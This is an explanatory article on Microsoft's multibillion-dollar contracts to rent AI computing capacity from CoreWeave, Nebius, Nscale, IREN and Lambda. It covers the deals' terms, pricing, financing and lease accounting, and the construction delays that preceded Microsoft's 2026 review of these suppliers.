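# Microsoft's contracts to rent AI computing capacity from CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, IREN and Lambda

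## How Microsoft became CoreWeave's largest customer, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft runs one of the largest general clouds in the world, but since 2023 it has also rented computing capacity in other companies' data centres. It rents AI chips, along with the buildings and power they need, from CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, IREN and Lambda, all far smaller companies. By November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to the five, and in autumn 2026 it began to review the partnerships. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, was the first of these suppliers, and for several years most of its revenue came from Microsoft.

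### What a GPU cloud sells

A cloud company owns computers and rents out time on them. The owners of the biggest clouds, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and they sell hundreds of services to almost every kind of business. A neocloud mainly sells access to graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which are made by Nvidia. These chips carry out a large number of simple calculations at once, as training and running a large AI model requires.

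CoreWeave adds its own software for scheduling jobs, storing data and monitoring the machines, and argues in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that general-purpose clouds were never designed for this work. That is partly a sales pitch, since hyperscalers also train large models in their own data centres. The difference in funding is harder to dispute. Microsoft and its peers pay for data centres with cash from their businesses, while a neocloud has to use outside money (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

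Buyers and sellers measure capacity in both GPUs and megawatts. The number and generation of the GPUs determine how much computing a customer gets, while the megawatts limit how many of those GPUs can run. Adding megawatts is the slow part, because grid connections, transformers and cooling plant take far longer to arrange than a delivery of chips. Megawatt figures usually refer to IT load, the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overheads. A rack of 72 GB300s, the Nvidia chips in most of the 2025 contracts, draws very roughly 135 kilowatts, so one megawatt of IT load runs about seven racks, or some 500 GPUs.

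CoreWeave's active power grew from just over 10 MW in 2022 to 70 MW in 2023, 360 MW in 2024, 850 MW in 2025 and 1.5 GW by the middle of 2026, according to its *2Q26 Results* (2026). By August 2026 it had contracts for about 4.2 GW, but well over half of that power was not yet running any customer's chips.

### Why Microsoft ran short

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so the chatbot ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Its sudden popularity increased demand on Azure just as Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to its search engine and office software. Microsoft had not planned for that much demand. A large data centre takes years to build, and in early 2023 buyers were waiting months for Nvidia's best GPUs. In its annual report that July, Microsoft added GPUs to the list of things its data centres depended on, alongside land,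 energy and networking equipment.

CoreWeave had chips and the space and power to run them. Its founders, former commodity traders, began mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on GPUs in 2017 and moved into renting out the hardware before Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. Nvidia was both a supplier and an investor. On 1 June 2023, CNBC reported that Microsoft had agreed to spend potentially billions of dollars over several years on CoreWeave's infrastructure, partly to ensure that OpenAI had enough computing power. So from the beginning, much of Microsoft's need for CoreWeave's machines came from OpenAI.

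### Microsoft's share of the revenue

Microsoft accounted for 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to CoreWeave's March 2025 share-sale prospectus. Its share was about 67% in 2025, according to the risk factors in CoreWeave's next annual filing. Multiplying each share by CoreWeave's revenue for that year gives roughly what Microsoft paid.

| Period | CoreWeave's revenue | Largest customer's share | Implied payments |
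|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | 35% (Microsoft) | $80 million |
| 2024 | $1.92 billion | 62% (Microsoft) | $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | $5.13 billion | about 67% (Microsoft) | $3.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45% (unnamed, very likely Microsoft) | $0.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $3.66 billion | 30% (unnamed) | $1.1 billion |

The 2026 rows need care because CoreWeave's quarterly filings identify large customers only by letter. In its first-quarter report, CoreWeave (2026) listed a Customer A at 45% of revenue, down from 72% a year earlier, and a Customer B at 20%. Customer A is almost certainly Microsoft, which supplied 67% of revenue for all of 2025. The inference is weaker for the third quarter. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, gives the largest customer's share as 30% and warns that the letter in the filing is not the buyer's name.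 Microsoft may no longer be the largest customer, but its share was at most 30%, less than half the 2025 figure.

Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue could have fallen without Microsoft cutting its spending, because other customers spent much more. Together they paid CoreWeave about $275 million in the first quarter of 2025 and at least $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Microsoft was still the largest customer in that quarter, it was paying more than in the first quarter of 2025.

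### Revenue now, contracts later

CoreWeave's backlog became less dependent on a single customer well before its revenue did. Backlog is contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet earned, usually because it has not yet delivered the capacity or the rental period still has years to run. CoreWeave reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that its backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, up from $15 billion a year before. No customer accounted for more than 35% of it, down from a maximum of 85% at the start of the year.

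Microsoft almost certainly accounted for 85% of the $15 billion backlog, or nearly $13 billion. By the end of 2025 its share was at most 35% of $66.8 billion, or about $23 billion. That is no more than seven years of payments at Microsoft's 2025 rate of $3.4 billion. The other customers paid about $1.7 billion that year and accounted for at least $43 billion of the backlog, about 26 times as much. Microsoft had signed early, so the chips it rented were already running and bringing in revenue, while CoreWeave still had to install most of the machines that newer customers had signed for.

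OpenAI and Meta were the main new customers. For the third quarter of 2025, Parameter lists a $6.5 billion expansion with OpenAI and a six-year agreement with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion. Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports a further $21 billion commitment from Meta and lists Anthropic as a new customer. CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion by the end of September 2026.

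None of this revenue is certain. According to CoreWeave's annual report, a committed contract starts either on a fixed date or when the company delivers the capacity. In its formal accounts, CoreWeave reports a stricter figure that excludes its estimates of service credits and of revenue it may lose through late delivery. That figure was $98.8 billion in March 2026, and CoreWeave expected to earn only 36% of it within two years. It expected to earn about the last 25% between the fifth and seventh years, when today's chips will be several generations old.

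### Turning a contract into debt

CoreWeave has lost money every year since 2023, so it borrows against its customer contracts to buy GPUs. Nearly all of its revenue comes from customers who have committed in advance, mostly for several years and on take-or-pay terms, which means they pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave places the chips and the contract in a subsidiary created for the loan. Lenders promise the subsidiary a fixed sum and release it in stages as the equipment arrives, an arrangement called a delayed-draw term loan. Once the machines are running, the customer's payments cover the operating costs and then the interest and principal, and CoreWeave keeps what remains. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips.

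Lenders prefer not to rely on GPUs as collateral because used GPUs lose value quickly, and a customer's contract is better security. An anchor customer, whose long contract allows the supplier to borrow and build, is therefore very important to a neocloud. As one of the very few companies with a top credit rating, Microsoft was about the best anchor customer CoreWeave could have found.

CoreWeave's first big loan of this kind was $2.3 billion in August 2023, from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. The interest rate was more than nine percentage points above the benchmark, for a total close to 15%. CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell as it built a track record. The company says it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points during 2025, and Parameter (2026) reported a floating rate near 6% on the largest of its new loans in early 2026.

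By the autumn investors had become much more nervous. Wheatley (2026) noted in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the yield on some CoreWeave bonds had passed 16%. Those bonds are backed by the company's general promise to pay. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that early talks on CoreWeave's next contract-backed loan pointed to a rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds were paying. Judging by that gap, a good customer's contract saves the company that holds it roughly $70 million a year in interest on every billion dollars borrowed.

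At the end of September 2026 CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion. It paid $846 million in interest for the quarter, which was 23% of its revenue and four times its operating income. Dina quotes an analyst who called it "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave says it borrows to meet demand that customers have already signed for, and that it will sell no more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. It also relies increasingly on customers paying before delivery, and expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Customers that prepay are in effect lending to CoreWeave, and they bear some of the risk that the machines arrive late.

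### The turn of early 2025

Microsoft had not planned to keep renting at this pace. In a podcast interview in December 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the rentals as a one-off that happened because ChatGPT had caught everyone unprepared. He said Microsoft was no longer short of chips but was short of power. Over the next few months, Microsoft appeared to pull back in two ways.

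Microsoft slowed some of its own data-centre expansion in early 2025. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled leases with at least two data-centre operators in the United States, amounting to a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they raised their estimate to about two gigawatts of projects abandoned in the United States and Europe over six months, and linked the retreat to a decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work. The estimates of the slowdown's size rest on this one bank's research, which drew on industry contacts, and Microsoft never confirmed them. Microsoft said it might pace its building in some areas but still planned to spend more than $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. In April it acknowledged that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion development in Ohio.

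Accounts of Microsoft's dealings with CoreWeave conflict. On 6 March the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its agreements with CoreWeave over missed deadlines and other delivery problems. CoreWeave, then weeks away from selling shares to the public, denied this and said that no customer had cancelled a contract or backed out of a commitment. Later that month the news site Semafor reported instead that Microsoft had chosen not to use an option to buy nearly $12 billion of further capacity, and that OpenAI had taken the capacity.

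Semafor's version fits the known facts better. Letting an option lapse does not cancel a contract, so Semafor's story and CoreWeave's denial can both be true. The sums also match. On 10 March CoreWeave announced a five-year contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, under which OpenAI was to receive $350 million of CoreWeave's shares. CoreWeave's accounts record this share issue as 9 million shares going to a "strategic customer" at the $40 offer price. It is still unclear whether late deliveries helped to put Microsoft off, as CoreWeave's denial covers cancelled contracts but not Microsoft's reasons for not wanting more capacity.

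The contract let OpenAI rent from CoreWeave directly instead of through Microsoft. Until January 2025, OpenAI had needed Microsoft's consent to rent from anyone else. That month the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to provide any new capacity OpenAI wanted and let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. OpenAI added up to $4 billion to its CoreWeave contract in May, and the September expansion took the total to $22.4 billion. By the middle of the year, OpenAI may already have accounted for more of CoreWeave's backlog than Microsoft did. BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* puts the largest customer's share of backlog at about 50% in the second quarter, or about $15 billion, and OpenAI had by then signed for up to $15.9 billion.

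If Microsoft held back because it expected supply to catch up with demand, that expectation proved wrong within months. Cancelling early-stage projects left the company with less capacity in reserve, but it could not have caused the shortage of 2025, since those sites would have opened a year or more later. In January 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected Azure's capacity to be roughly in line with demand by the end of June. In April she said the constraints would last beyond June, and on 30 July she told analysts that Microsoft would remain short of capacity until at least December.

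## The contracts of September to November 2025

Less than six weeks after Hood's warning, Microsoft was renting computing capacity again, on a much larger scale. Between 8 September and 3 November 2025 it announced contracts with four suppliers besides CoreWeave. Nebius is an Amsterdam company built from the international businesses of Yandex, the Russian internet group. IREN, from Sydney, made its money mining bitcoin. Nscale is a British start-up that spun out of a crypto miner in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Lambda, of San Francisco, was founded in 2012 and had worked with Microsoft for eight years.

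### The terms

In the table, "reported" marks a figure from unnamed sources or secondary accounts, and a dash marks a term the companies did not announce.

| Supplier and site | Value | Length | GPUs | Power | Promised delivery | Upfront payment | Microsoft's exit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius: Vineland, New Jersey | $17.4 billion, or up to $19.4 billion with extra services | five years | more than 100,000 GB300s (reported) | up to 300 MW for the whole site | nine stages in 2025 and 2026 | about $6.96 billion (40%) | may end a stage over lateness or poor uptime |
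| Nscale: Texas | up to $14 billion (reported) | — | about 104,000 GB300s | about 240 MW | from the third quarter of 2026 | — | — |
| Nscale and Aker: Narvik, Norway | about $6.2 billion | five years | about 52,000 GB300s | — | in stages from 2026 | — | — |
| Nscale: Loughton, England | — | — | about 23,000 GB300s | 50 MW | from the first quarter of 2027 | — | — |
| Nscale: Sines, Portugal | — | multi-year | about 12,600 GB300s | — | from the first quarter of 2026 | — | — |
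| IREN: Childress, Texas | about $9.7 billion | five years on average | GB300s, number not stated | 200 MW of IT load | four buildings during 2026 | 20% of each stage | may terminate over missed delivery dates |
| Lambda: site not announced | "multibillion-dollar" | multi-year | tens of thousands, including GB300s | — | — | — | — |

The quality of this information varies a lot. Nebius and IREN are listed in New York, so they had to describe their contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lambda was a private company, and Lambda (2025) announced its agreement without giving a value, length, site or date. Nscale (2025) gave chip numbers for its four sites and opening dates for all except Narvik, but no prices. The Narvik price is public because Nscale's partner there, the Norwegian investment company Aker, is listed in Oslo. Aker (2025) called the Narvik agreement binding and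 valued it at about $6.2 billion.

The remaining Nscale figures come from less direct sources. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) put the four Nscale sites at about $23 billion, citing people familiar with the arrangement. The research firm Sacra gives "up to $14B" for Texas, as does the headline of European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*, without the "up to". Nscale originally announced that Microsoft had an option on a further 700 MW in Texas from late 2027, but said in a correction dated 5 November 2026 that this was incorrect. The site could still grow to 700 MW, but Microsoft apparently never had a right to the extra power.

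### Who carries which risk

Microsoft has to pay Nebius whether or not it uses the chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), which cites Nebius's annual report. Microsoft therefore bears the risk of not needing a stage once it is running. Nebius bears most of the risk of building late. If it misses a delivery date or its machines are down too often, Microsoft can claim credits against its bill or end that stage and keep the others.

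Nebius receives the $6.96 billion "upfront" payment only as it deploys each stage and makes it available. At the end of 2025, it held about $1.58 billion in advance payments from all its customers. Even if all of it came from Microsoft, more than three quarters of the upfront money was still to come. Nebius invoices the rest of the contract monthly until October 2031.

IREN is more exposed. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company ordered about $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell on the day it signed with Microsoft. It must pay Dell for each batch within 30 days of shipping, and the parent company guarantees the debt unconditionally. Microsoft's obligations begin only when it accepts the finished capacity. If the chips arrive before the building is ready, IREN must pay Dell without receiving rent, and after a grace period Microsoft may end the contract. IREN finished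 the first of the four buildings in August 2026, as The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reported.

Microsoft's prepayment softens this a little. Microsoft pays 20% of each stage's value before the delivery date, or $1.94 billion across the contract, which covers a third of the Dell order. IREN deducts the money from Microsoft's bills starting after the second year, so the prepayment is in effect an interest-free loan. If the deductions run evenly through years three to five, IREN has each dollar for an average of about three and a half years. At 7% interest, about what lenders were discussing for CoreWeave's contract-backed debt in late 2026, that saves IREN roughly $475 million, or 5% of the contract's value.

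### What Microsoft agreed to pay

IREN's contract is the easiest to price because the company published both the value and the IT load. The contract is worth $9.7 billion over five years, or $1.94 billion a year. With 200 MW of IT load, that is $9.7 million per megawatt a year. The four buildings use about 300 MW of the site's grid power once cooling and other overheads are included, and dividing by that figure gives $6.5 million per megawatt a year.

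The Texas contract works out to about $135,000 per GPU ($14 billion for 104,000 GPUs). Nscale has not announced the contract's length, but five years is a reasonable guess because the Narvik contract has that term. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the price would be $3.07 per GPU-hour. It would be $3.84 over four years and $2.56 over six.

For Nebius, the calculation gives only a maximum price. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bets $33 Billion on Neoclouds to Ease AI Crunch* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft would get more than 100,000 GB300s. Dividing the full $19.4 billion by 100,000 chips gives $4.43 per chip per hour, and a higher chip count would lower that price. The $17.4 billion that Microsoft has firmly committed gives $3.97 for the same number of chips.

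IREN did not say how many GPUs Microsoft would get, but its investor slides allow an estimate. The company expected the contract to bring its total to 100,000 GPUs, with about 23,000 of those in British Columbia, which leaves roughly 77,000 for Microsoft.

| Contract | Price per GPU | Price per GPU-hour over five years | Price per megawatt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, at the $19.4 billion maximum | at most $194,000 | at most $4.43 | — |
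| Nscale, Texas (term assumed) | $135,000 | $3.07 | $11.7 million |
| IREN (GPU number estimated) | $126,000 | $2.88 | $9.7 million |
| Nscale and Aker, Narvik | $119,000 | $2.72 | — |

The estimated Texas price is probably a little too high. If Nscale's contracts total $23 billion, subtracting $14 billion for Texas and $6.2 billion for Narvik leaves $2.8 billion for the 35,600 chips in Loughton and Sines, or only $79,000 per chip. Those two sites may have shorter terms, or "up to $14 billion" may be a maximum that the parties do not expect to reach. If Loughton and Sines were priced like Narvik, Texas would come to about $12.6 billion, or $2.76 per chip per hour, and most of the contracts would fall within a narrow range a little under $3.

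The racks are only part of the cost of supplying computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* compares the $19.4 billion Nebius contract with about $4.2 billion for the racks alone, which makes renting look more expensive than it is. IREN's budget for chips, networking, software and installation works out at about $75,000 per GPU, nearly twice the per-GPU figure from Tom's Hardware, and the buildings are an additional cost.

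According to its slides, IREN expected to spend $14 million to $16 million per megawatt on the data centres, or about $3 billion, in addition to $5.8 billion on equipment. It expected to keep 85% of the $9.7 billion in rent, or $8.2 billion, after power, repairs and other direct running costs. On these estimates, Microsoft's payments over five years would fall slightly short of the project's cost of about $8.8 billion, even before interest and head-office costs. Microsoft was therefore paying close to cost, at least in this case, and IREN would make a profit only if the buildings, and perhaps the old chips, still earned something after the contract ended.

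### Comparison with 2026 prices

By the summer of 2026, new customers were paying far more. On its second-quarter earnings call, Nebius (2026) said contracts of one to three years were priced at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt. It was negotiating $40 million to $50 million for blocks of capacity lasting up to six months. In the third quarter, its annual contract value passed $25 million per megawatt and its average price per GPU-hour rose more than 20% from the previous quarter, according to Eastmoney's *Nebius第三季度GPU小时价格平均上涨逾20% 短期集群价格超过预留价格两倍* (2026).

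Set against IREN's $9.7 million, the mid-2026 price for one to three years is between 2.1 and 2.6 times as high. Some of that gap has nothing to do with rising prices:

- A supplier renting for two years takes the risk of finding another customer for ageing chips, and charges for it. Microsoft's five years cover most of a GPU's useful life.

- Nebius sells its mid-length contracts mainly as a cloud service with its own software on top. Microsoft takes dedicated machines and has its own software.

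- Much of the capacity in the newer deals starts in late 2026 or 2027, as Nebius begins to install Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. A megawatt of newer chips may cost more and do more work.

- Nebius did not say on the call whether its megawatts measure IT load.

The payment terms, however, widen the real gap. Customers in the 2026 deals paid 50% to 60% of the associated capital cost upfront, while Microsoft's prepayment to IREN is about 22% of the combined cost of the chips and buildings.

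Nebius also treats long contracts with highly rated customers as a separate kind of business, which it values because lenders like them. In July 2026 it borrowed $775 million against one such contract at 2.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. It did not name the customer or give a current price for contracts of this type. A five-year deal would presumably have cost Microsoft less than $20 million per megawatt in 2026 too, but how much less is unknown.

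It is much clearer that prices rose than by how much. Nebius auctioned capacity on Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, and the winning bid was 15% above the highest price it had ever charged for them. Both prices were for Blackwell chips, so a change of chip family does not explain the increase. Higher prices also made Microsoft's right to end a contract over late delivery less useful in bargaining, since replacement capacity would probably cost more.

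### Why Microsoft rented

The simplest reason for renting was speed. In October 2025 Hood again extended her forecast of the shortage, to at least June 2026. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud division, described the AI market that autumn as a land grab in which the company did not want to hold back. A new Microsoft data centre planned at that point would have opened too late to help. Nebius promised its first machines within months, and IREN budgeted about $2 million per megawatt, or $400 million in all, solely to finish its four buildings by the end of 2026.

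The suppliers could promise such dates because they already had power. IREN's site at Childress had 750 MW available from its bitcoin business, and Jonathan Tinter, Microsoft's head of business development, said IREN's "secured power capacity" was one reason Microsoft chose it. Nscale leased its Texas site from Ionic Digital, another bitcoin miner. Narvik was attractive because it had plentiful hydropower and little local demand for it, according to *The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub* (Welsch, 2025), an article on Microsoft's website.

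Nadella said in December 2024 that power was the bottleneck. In a podcast interview at the start of November 2025, he said Microsoft had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply.

This explains why Microsoft would rent buildings, but not why it also rented chips if it had some of its own in storage. One reason is surely that Nebius, IREN and Nscale wanted to sell computing, which brings in much more revenue per megawatt than an empty hall. Renting the chips also meant that the suppliers had to raise most of the money for them. Nadella said in another interview that month, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that he did not want Microsoft to own too much of any one generation of hardware.

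Microsoft also wanted to keep its own data centres free for paying customers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Nebius chips were for internal teams that build large language models and a consumer AI assistant. That description fits Microsoft AI better than CoreAI, the developer tools group that Tom's Hardware guessed was meant. Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman, runs the consumer version of Copilot and had released its first large in-house language model in August 2025. Moving this work elsewhere makes commercial sense because a training run can happen almost anywhere with enough chips, while a business that rents GPUs on Azure often wants them close to its data and buys storage and other services as well.

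The account that Microsoft rents chips for internal use and uses its own for customers is well supported for Nebius, the largest single contract, but has little support for the others. Nscale said that Loughton would power Azure services and that Sines would offer European customers AI computing inside the European Union. Tinter described IREN's capacity as being for Microsoft's customers. Lambda mentioned only general demand from AI assistants and businesses.

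### Capital spending or running cost

Another reason often given for renting is that it keeps spending on chips off Microsoft's books. A news report on the IREN contract carried by LexisNexis said Microsoft would "sidestep heavy capital spending on chips that will lose value". Whether this is true depends on how accounting rules classify each contract.

Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of identifiable equipment, such as a particular set of GPUs. If the supplier can freely move the customer's work between machines and benefits from doing so, the customer is buying a service. The customer then records the cost as it uses the service, and none of it counts as capital spending.

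A lease is either a finance lease or an operating lease. A finance lease resembles a purchase, and Microsoft includes it in the capital spending figure it gives investors. Microsoft leaves operating leases out of that figure and spreads the rent over the term as a running cost, though both kinds appear on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. The two most relevant here are whether the term covers most of the equipment's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%, and whether the payments, discounted to today's money, come to nearly all of the equipment's value, commonly at least 90%.

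Microsoft assumes that its servers last up to six years. Five years is 83% of that, so a five-year lease of new, dedicated GPUs would normally be a finance lease. The building lasts for decades, so its lease usually would not be, and electricity and maintenance are services. A single contract can therefore count partly as capital spending and partly as running costs. The suppliers' announcements do not show how Microsoft has divided these contracts between the two, but it seems unlikely that renting kept all of the chips out of its capital spending.

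Renting changes when Microsoft reports the spending. A lease enters the accounts when the customer can use the equipment, so Microsoft could promise billions of dollars in November 2025 and report most of the resulting capital spending in 2026 or later. Renting does less to protect Microsoft from the chips' loss of value, because it has to pay for five years even if much better processors come out in the second. IREN's figures suggest that those payments roughly cover the chips and the buildings together. The risk Microsoft avoids is mostly uncertainty about the equipment's value in 2031.

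### From $33 billion to more than $60 billion

On 2 October 2025 Bloomberg put Microsoft's neocloud commitments at $33 billion. That included $19.4 billion for Nebius, a figure that counts extra services Microsoft may never buy. By 4 November the total was more than $60 billion. The Texas contract, at up to $14 billion, and IREN's $9.7 billion contract account for nearly $24 billion of the increase. At least $3 billion more must have come from Lambda or other additions.

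The October figure looks too low. Subtracting the Nebius contract leaves $13.6 billion for CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, but the Narvik contract alone was worth $6.2 billion, and Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's backlog had been nearly $13 billion at the start of the year. Bloomberg may have counted only part of the CoreWeave contracts. The later total of "more than $60 billion" looks too low for the same reason, so it is best read as a minimum for what Microsoft had promised to pay if its suppliers delivered everything on time.

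Very little of the new capacity existed yet. Nebius delivered the first of its nine stages in November 2025, Nscale's earliest delivery date was in the first quarter of 2026, and Dell was due to start shipping IREN's chips in March 2026.

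## Late deliveries and Microsoft's review of its suppliers in 2026

Microsoft kept signing contracts in early 2026 while its suppliers were still building. Nscale's prospectus for a planned share sale lists up to $43.8 billion of work for Microsoft, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). The contracts were signed between September 2025 and April 2026 and run to December 2033. Bloomberg had put the first four Nscale sites at about $23 billion. Unless the two totals count different things, Microsoft added roughly $20 billion of Nscale contracts in about six months.

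### The West Virginia letter of intent

On 17 March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with up to 1.35 GW of computing capacity at Monarch, a campus it was buying in Mason County, West Virginia. Deliveries would start in late 2027. The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) put the number of chips at about 430,000, more than twice as many as at Nscale's four 2025 sites combined.

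A letter of intent normally obliges nobody to buy or sell anything. Nscale's announcement doesn't specify whether its letter with Microsoft is binding, but *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, in the newsletter measuredai, describes it as non-binding. Such letters sometimes include a few enforceable clauses, for example on confidentiality or talks with rival bidders, and it is unclear whether this one does. Under the structure the two companies outlined, Microsoft would rent the computing for several years and lease the data centre for much longer. A contract on those terms would commit Microsoft to leasing the buildings well after the first chips were obsolete.

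Until then, Nscale and its lenders carry the risk. Nscale planned to spend more than $20 billion on the campus and its power plant, and measuredai estimates that the servers would cost roughly another $50 billion. The site would run on 864 gas engines with no connection to the public grid, which avoids the wait for one but means Nscale has to build a power station as well as a data centre.

Microsoft's plan to rent capacity at Monarch has since become less certain. In August, the AI company Anthropic agreed to a six-year contract at the same campus. According to measuredai, Microsoft's 1.35 GW was the entire computing capacity of the first phase, so any capacity Anthropic takes from that phase leaves less for Microsoft. In September, The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* still described Microsoft's commitment as a letter of intent.

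### Promises and deliveries

By the autumn, several of the 2025 contracts had reached or passed their first delivery dates.

| Site | Promised delivery | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IREN, Childress: Horizon 1 | during 2026 | Microsoft accepted it in August |
| IREN, Childress: Horizon 2 and 3 | during 2026 | status of each building unclear; some Childress capacity now due in January or February 2027 |
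| IREN, Childress: Horizon 4 | by the end of 2026 | no backup generators or cooling visible on 21 October |
| Nebius, Vineland | nine stages in 2025 and 2026 | first stage delivered in November 2025; about 140 MW may slip to 2027 |
| Nscale, Texas | from the third quarter of 2026 | going ahead; amount running unclear |
| Nscale and Aker, Narvik | in stages from 2026 | going ahead; amount running unclear |
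| Nscale, Sines | from the first quarter of 2026 | going ahead; amount running unclear |
| Nscale, Loughton | from the first quarter of 2027 | Microsoft withdrew in October |

The Horizon 4 and Vineland findings come from the research firm Aterio, whose analysis Business Insider published in early November. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) summarises it. For Horizon 4, Aterio examined a satellite photograph taken on 21 October, ten weeks before the deadline, which showed no generators or cooling units. These usually stand outside the building and are visible from above, so their absence is good evidence that the building was far from ready.

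A photograph cannot show how much of the indoor wiring and networking is finished, whether the missing equipment is in a warehouse nearby, who caused a delay, or whether the customer agreed to a later date. The last two matter a great deal at Childress. IREN said that a customer's design revision and suppliers' schedules had pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment in some of IREN's capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If that is the revision IREN meant, Microsoft caused part of the delay and would have a weaker case for ending the contract over it.

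IREN loses money either way. At the contract's average price, each of the four buildings should earn about $40 million a month. IREN owes Dell about $1.45 billion for one building's equipment, even if the building hasn't opened. IREN's AI revenue for the September quarter was $200 million. That is an annual rate of $800 million, a fifth of its target.

The problem at Vineland is electricity. DataOne, the company building the site for Nebius, had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose, then faced further delays getting approval to use fuel cells instead. In September regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without the required permits. Aterio estimates that about 140 MW may slip into 2027, nearly half of the 300 MW planned for the whole site. This estimate seems to be based more on the permit problems than on photographs, and could prove too pessimistic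 if approval comes quickly.

Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, reported that Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was six months late, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, attributes Nscale's problems in Norway to leaking cooling systems, regulatory hurdles and a fire. According to a ServerNews headline, the late site is Glomfjord, an older project, rather than Narvik, where Microsoft has its contract, so the 6.4 MW figure does not measure what Nscale has delivered to Microsoft. The delay is still a poor sign, because Nscale was struggling to finish 30 MW while promising Microsoft eight times as much in Texas.

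Nscale's revenue puts a rough upper limit on the computing capacity it had delivered by the summer of 2026. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company took in $140.6 million in the first half of the year and lost $1 billion. At the Narvik contract's price, the 12,600 chips promised for Sines would earn about $150 million in six months, and Narvik's 52,000 would earn about $620 million. Even if all of Nscale's revenue came from Microsoft, it could not have had much more than the equivalent of Sines running for the full six months.

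Late construction was common across the industry. ServerNews reports that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could slip to 2027 or later, and that Oracle, a far larger company than any neocloud, also had problems at sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that, halfway through 2026, builders had started only half of the projects due to open by the end of the year. The neoclouds may be no worse at building than other companies, but they have much less cash to cover a delay.

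### What the delays did to Microsoft's accounts

In late October 2026, Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for July to September, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said some capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies during the quarter arrived late. About three quarters of the capital spending, or $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

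The timing of leases explains the shortfall in spending better than weaker demand for AI does, since Microsoft reports a finance lease only once it can use the equipment. Suppose Microsoft treats the chips in one of IREN's buildings as a finance lease worth their purchase cost of $1.45 billion. It reports that amount in the September quarter if the building is ready in September, but in the March quarter if the building isn't ready until January. Microsoft has ordered the same chips in both cases, and if the building is late, customers are still waiting for them.

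On that basis, three or four buildings of this size starting late would explain the whole gap. Azure's revenue grew 48%, which suggests that customers had not lost interest. Microsoft probably lost some sales because the delay left it with less capacity to sell.

IREN had until the end of December to finish Horizon 4, so the building's lateness would reduce spending in the December quarter. Aterio's photograph of it therefore does not explain the September figure, although some coverage said it did. The capacity missing in September must have been due from earlier stages or other suppliers, and Microsoft did not name any.

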